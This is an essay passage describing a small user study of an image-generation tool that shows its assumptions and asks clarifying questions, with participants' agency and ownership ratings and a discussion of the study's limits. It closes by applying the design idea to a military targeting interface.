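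Someone who asks for a picture of a cat's party first sees a diagram of the scene. Solid borders mark what the user mentioned, such as the cat, and dashed borders mark what the tool has assumed, such as a patio. The user can change either. The tool also asks questions with three to five suggested answers, and a "You Decide" button lets the user leave a choice to the tool. The tool generates the picture only after this exchange.

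Eight people from the researchers' institution, most of them in AI research and engineering, used the tool for 30 minutes. They then rated its effect on a scale from 1 (diminished) to 5 (increased), where 3 meant no change. Their sense of agency averaged 4.09 and their sense of control 3.89. Ownership, the feeling that the work was their own, averaged 3.22, and their willingness to claim authorship averaged 2.75. All eight said the questions gave them more agency than their usual tools, and one said the questions exposed things they had not thought through.

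The study had no comparison group, and participants judged their usual tools from memory. Wang and Pushkarna present the results as hypotheses for larger studies. The ratings also measure feelings, which were a poor guide to performance in Yan's experiment. Wang and Pushkarna did not measure whether the finished work matched what people had intended.

The disagreements among participants are more informative than the averages. Half reported a strong sense of ownership. One of the others said that the tool had offered choices at every step, until it was no longer clear whether the result was what they had originally wanted. Another thought they would have felt more ownership if they had started with their own idea.

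A targeting system could show its assumptions in the same way. If the officer's task is to destroy the arms store, the software might assume that the strike should happen as soon as possible and with the largest bomb available. She could delete both assumptions before the search began, which would allow the software to find the night strike even if she had not thought of it herself. If the software let her replace them only with others from a short list, she would have the same complaint as the first participant.
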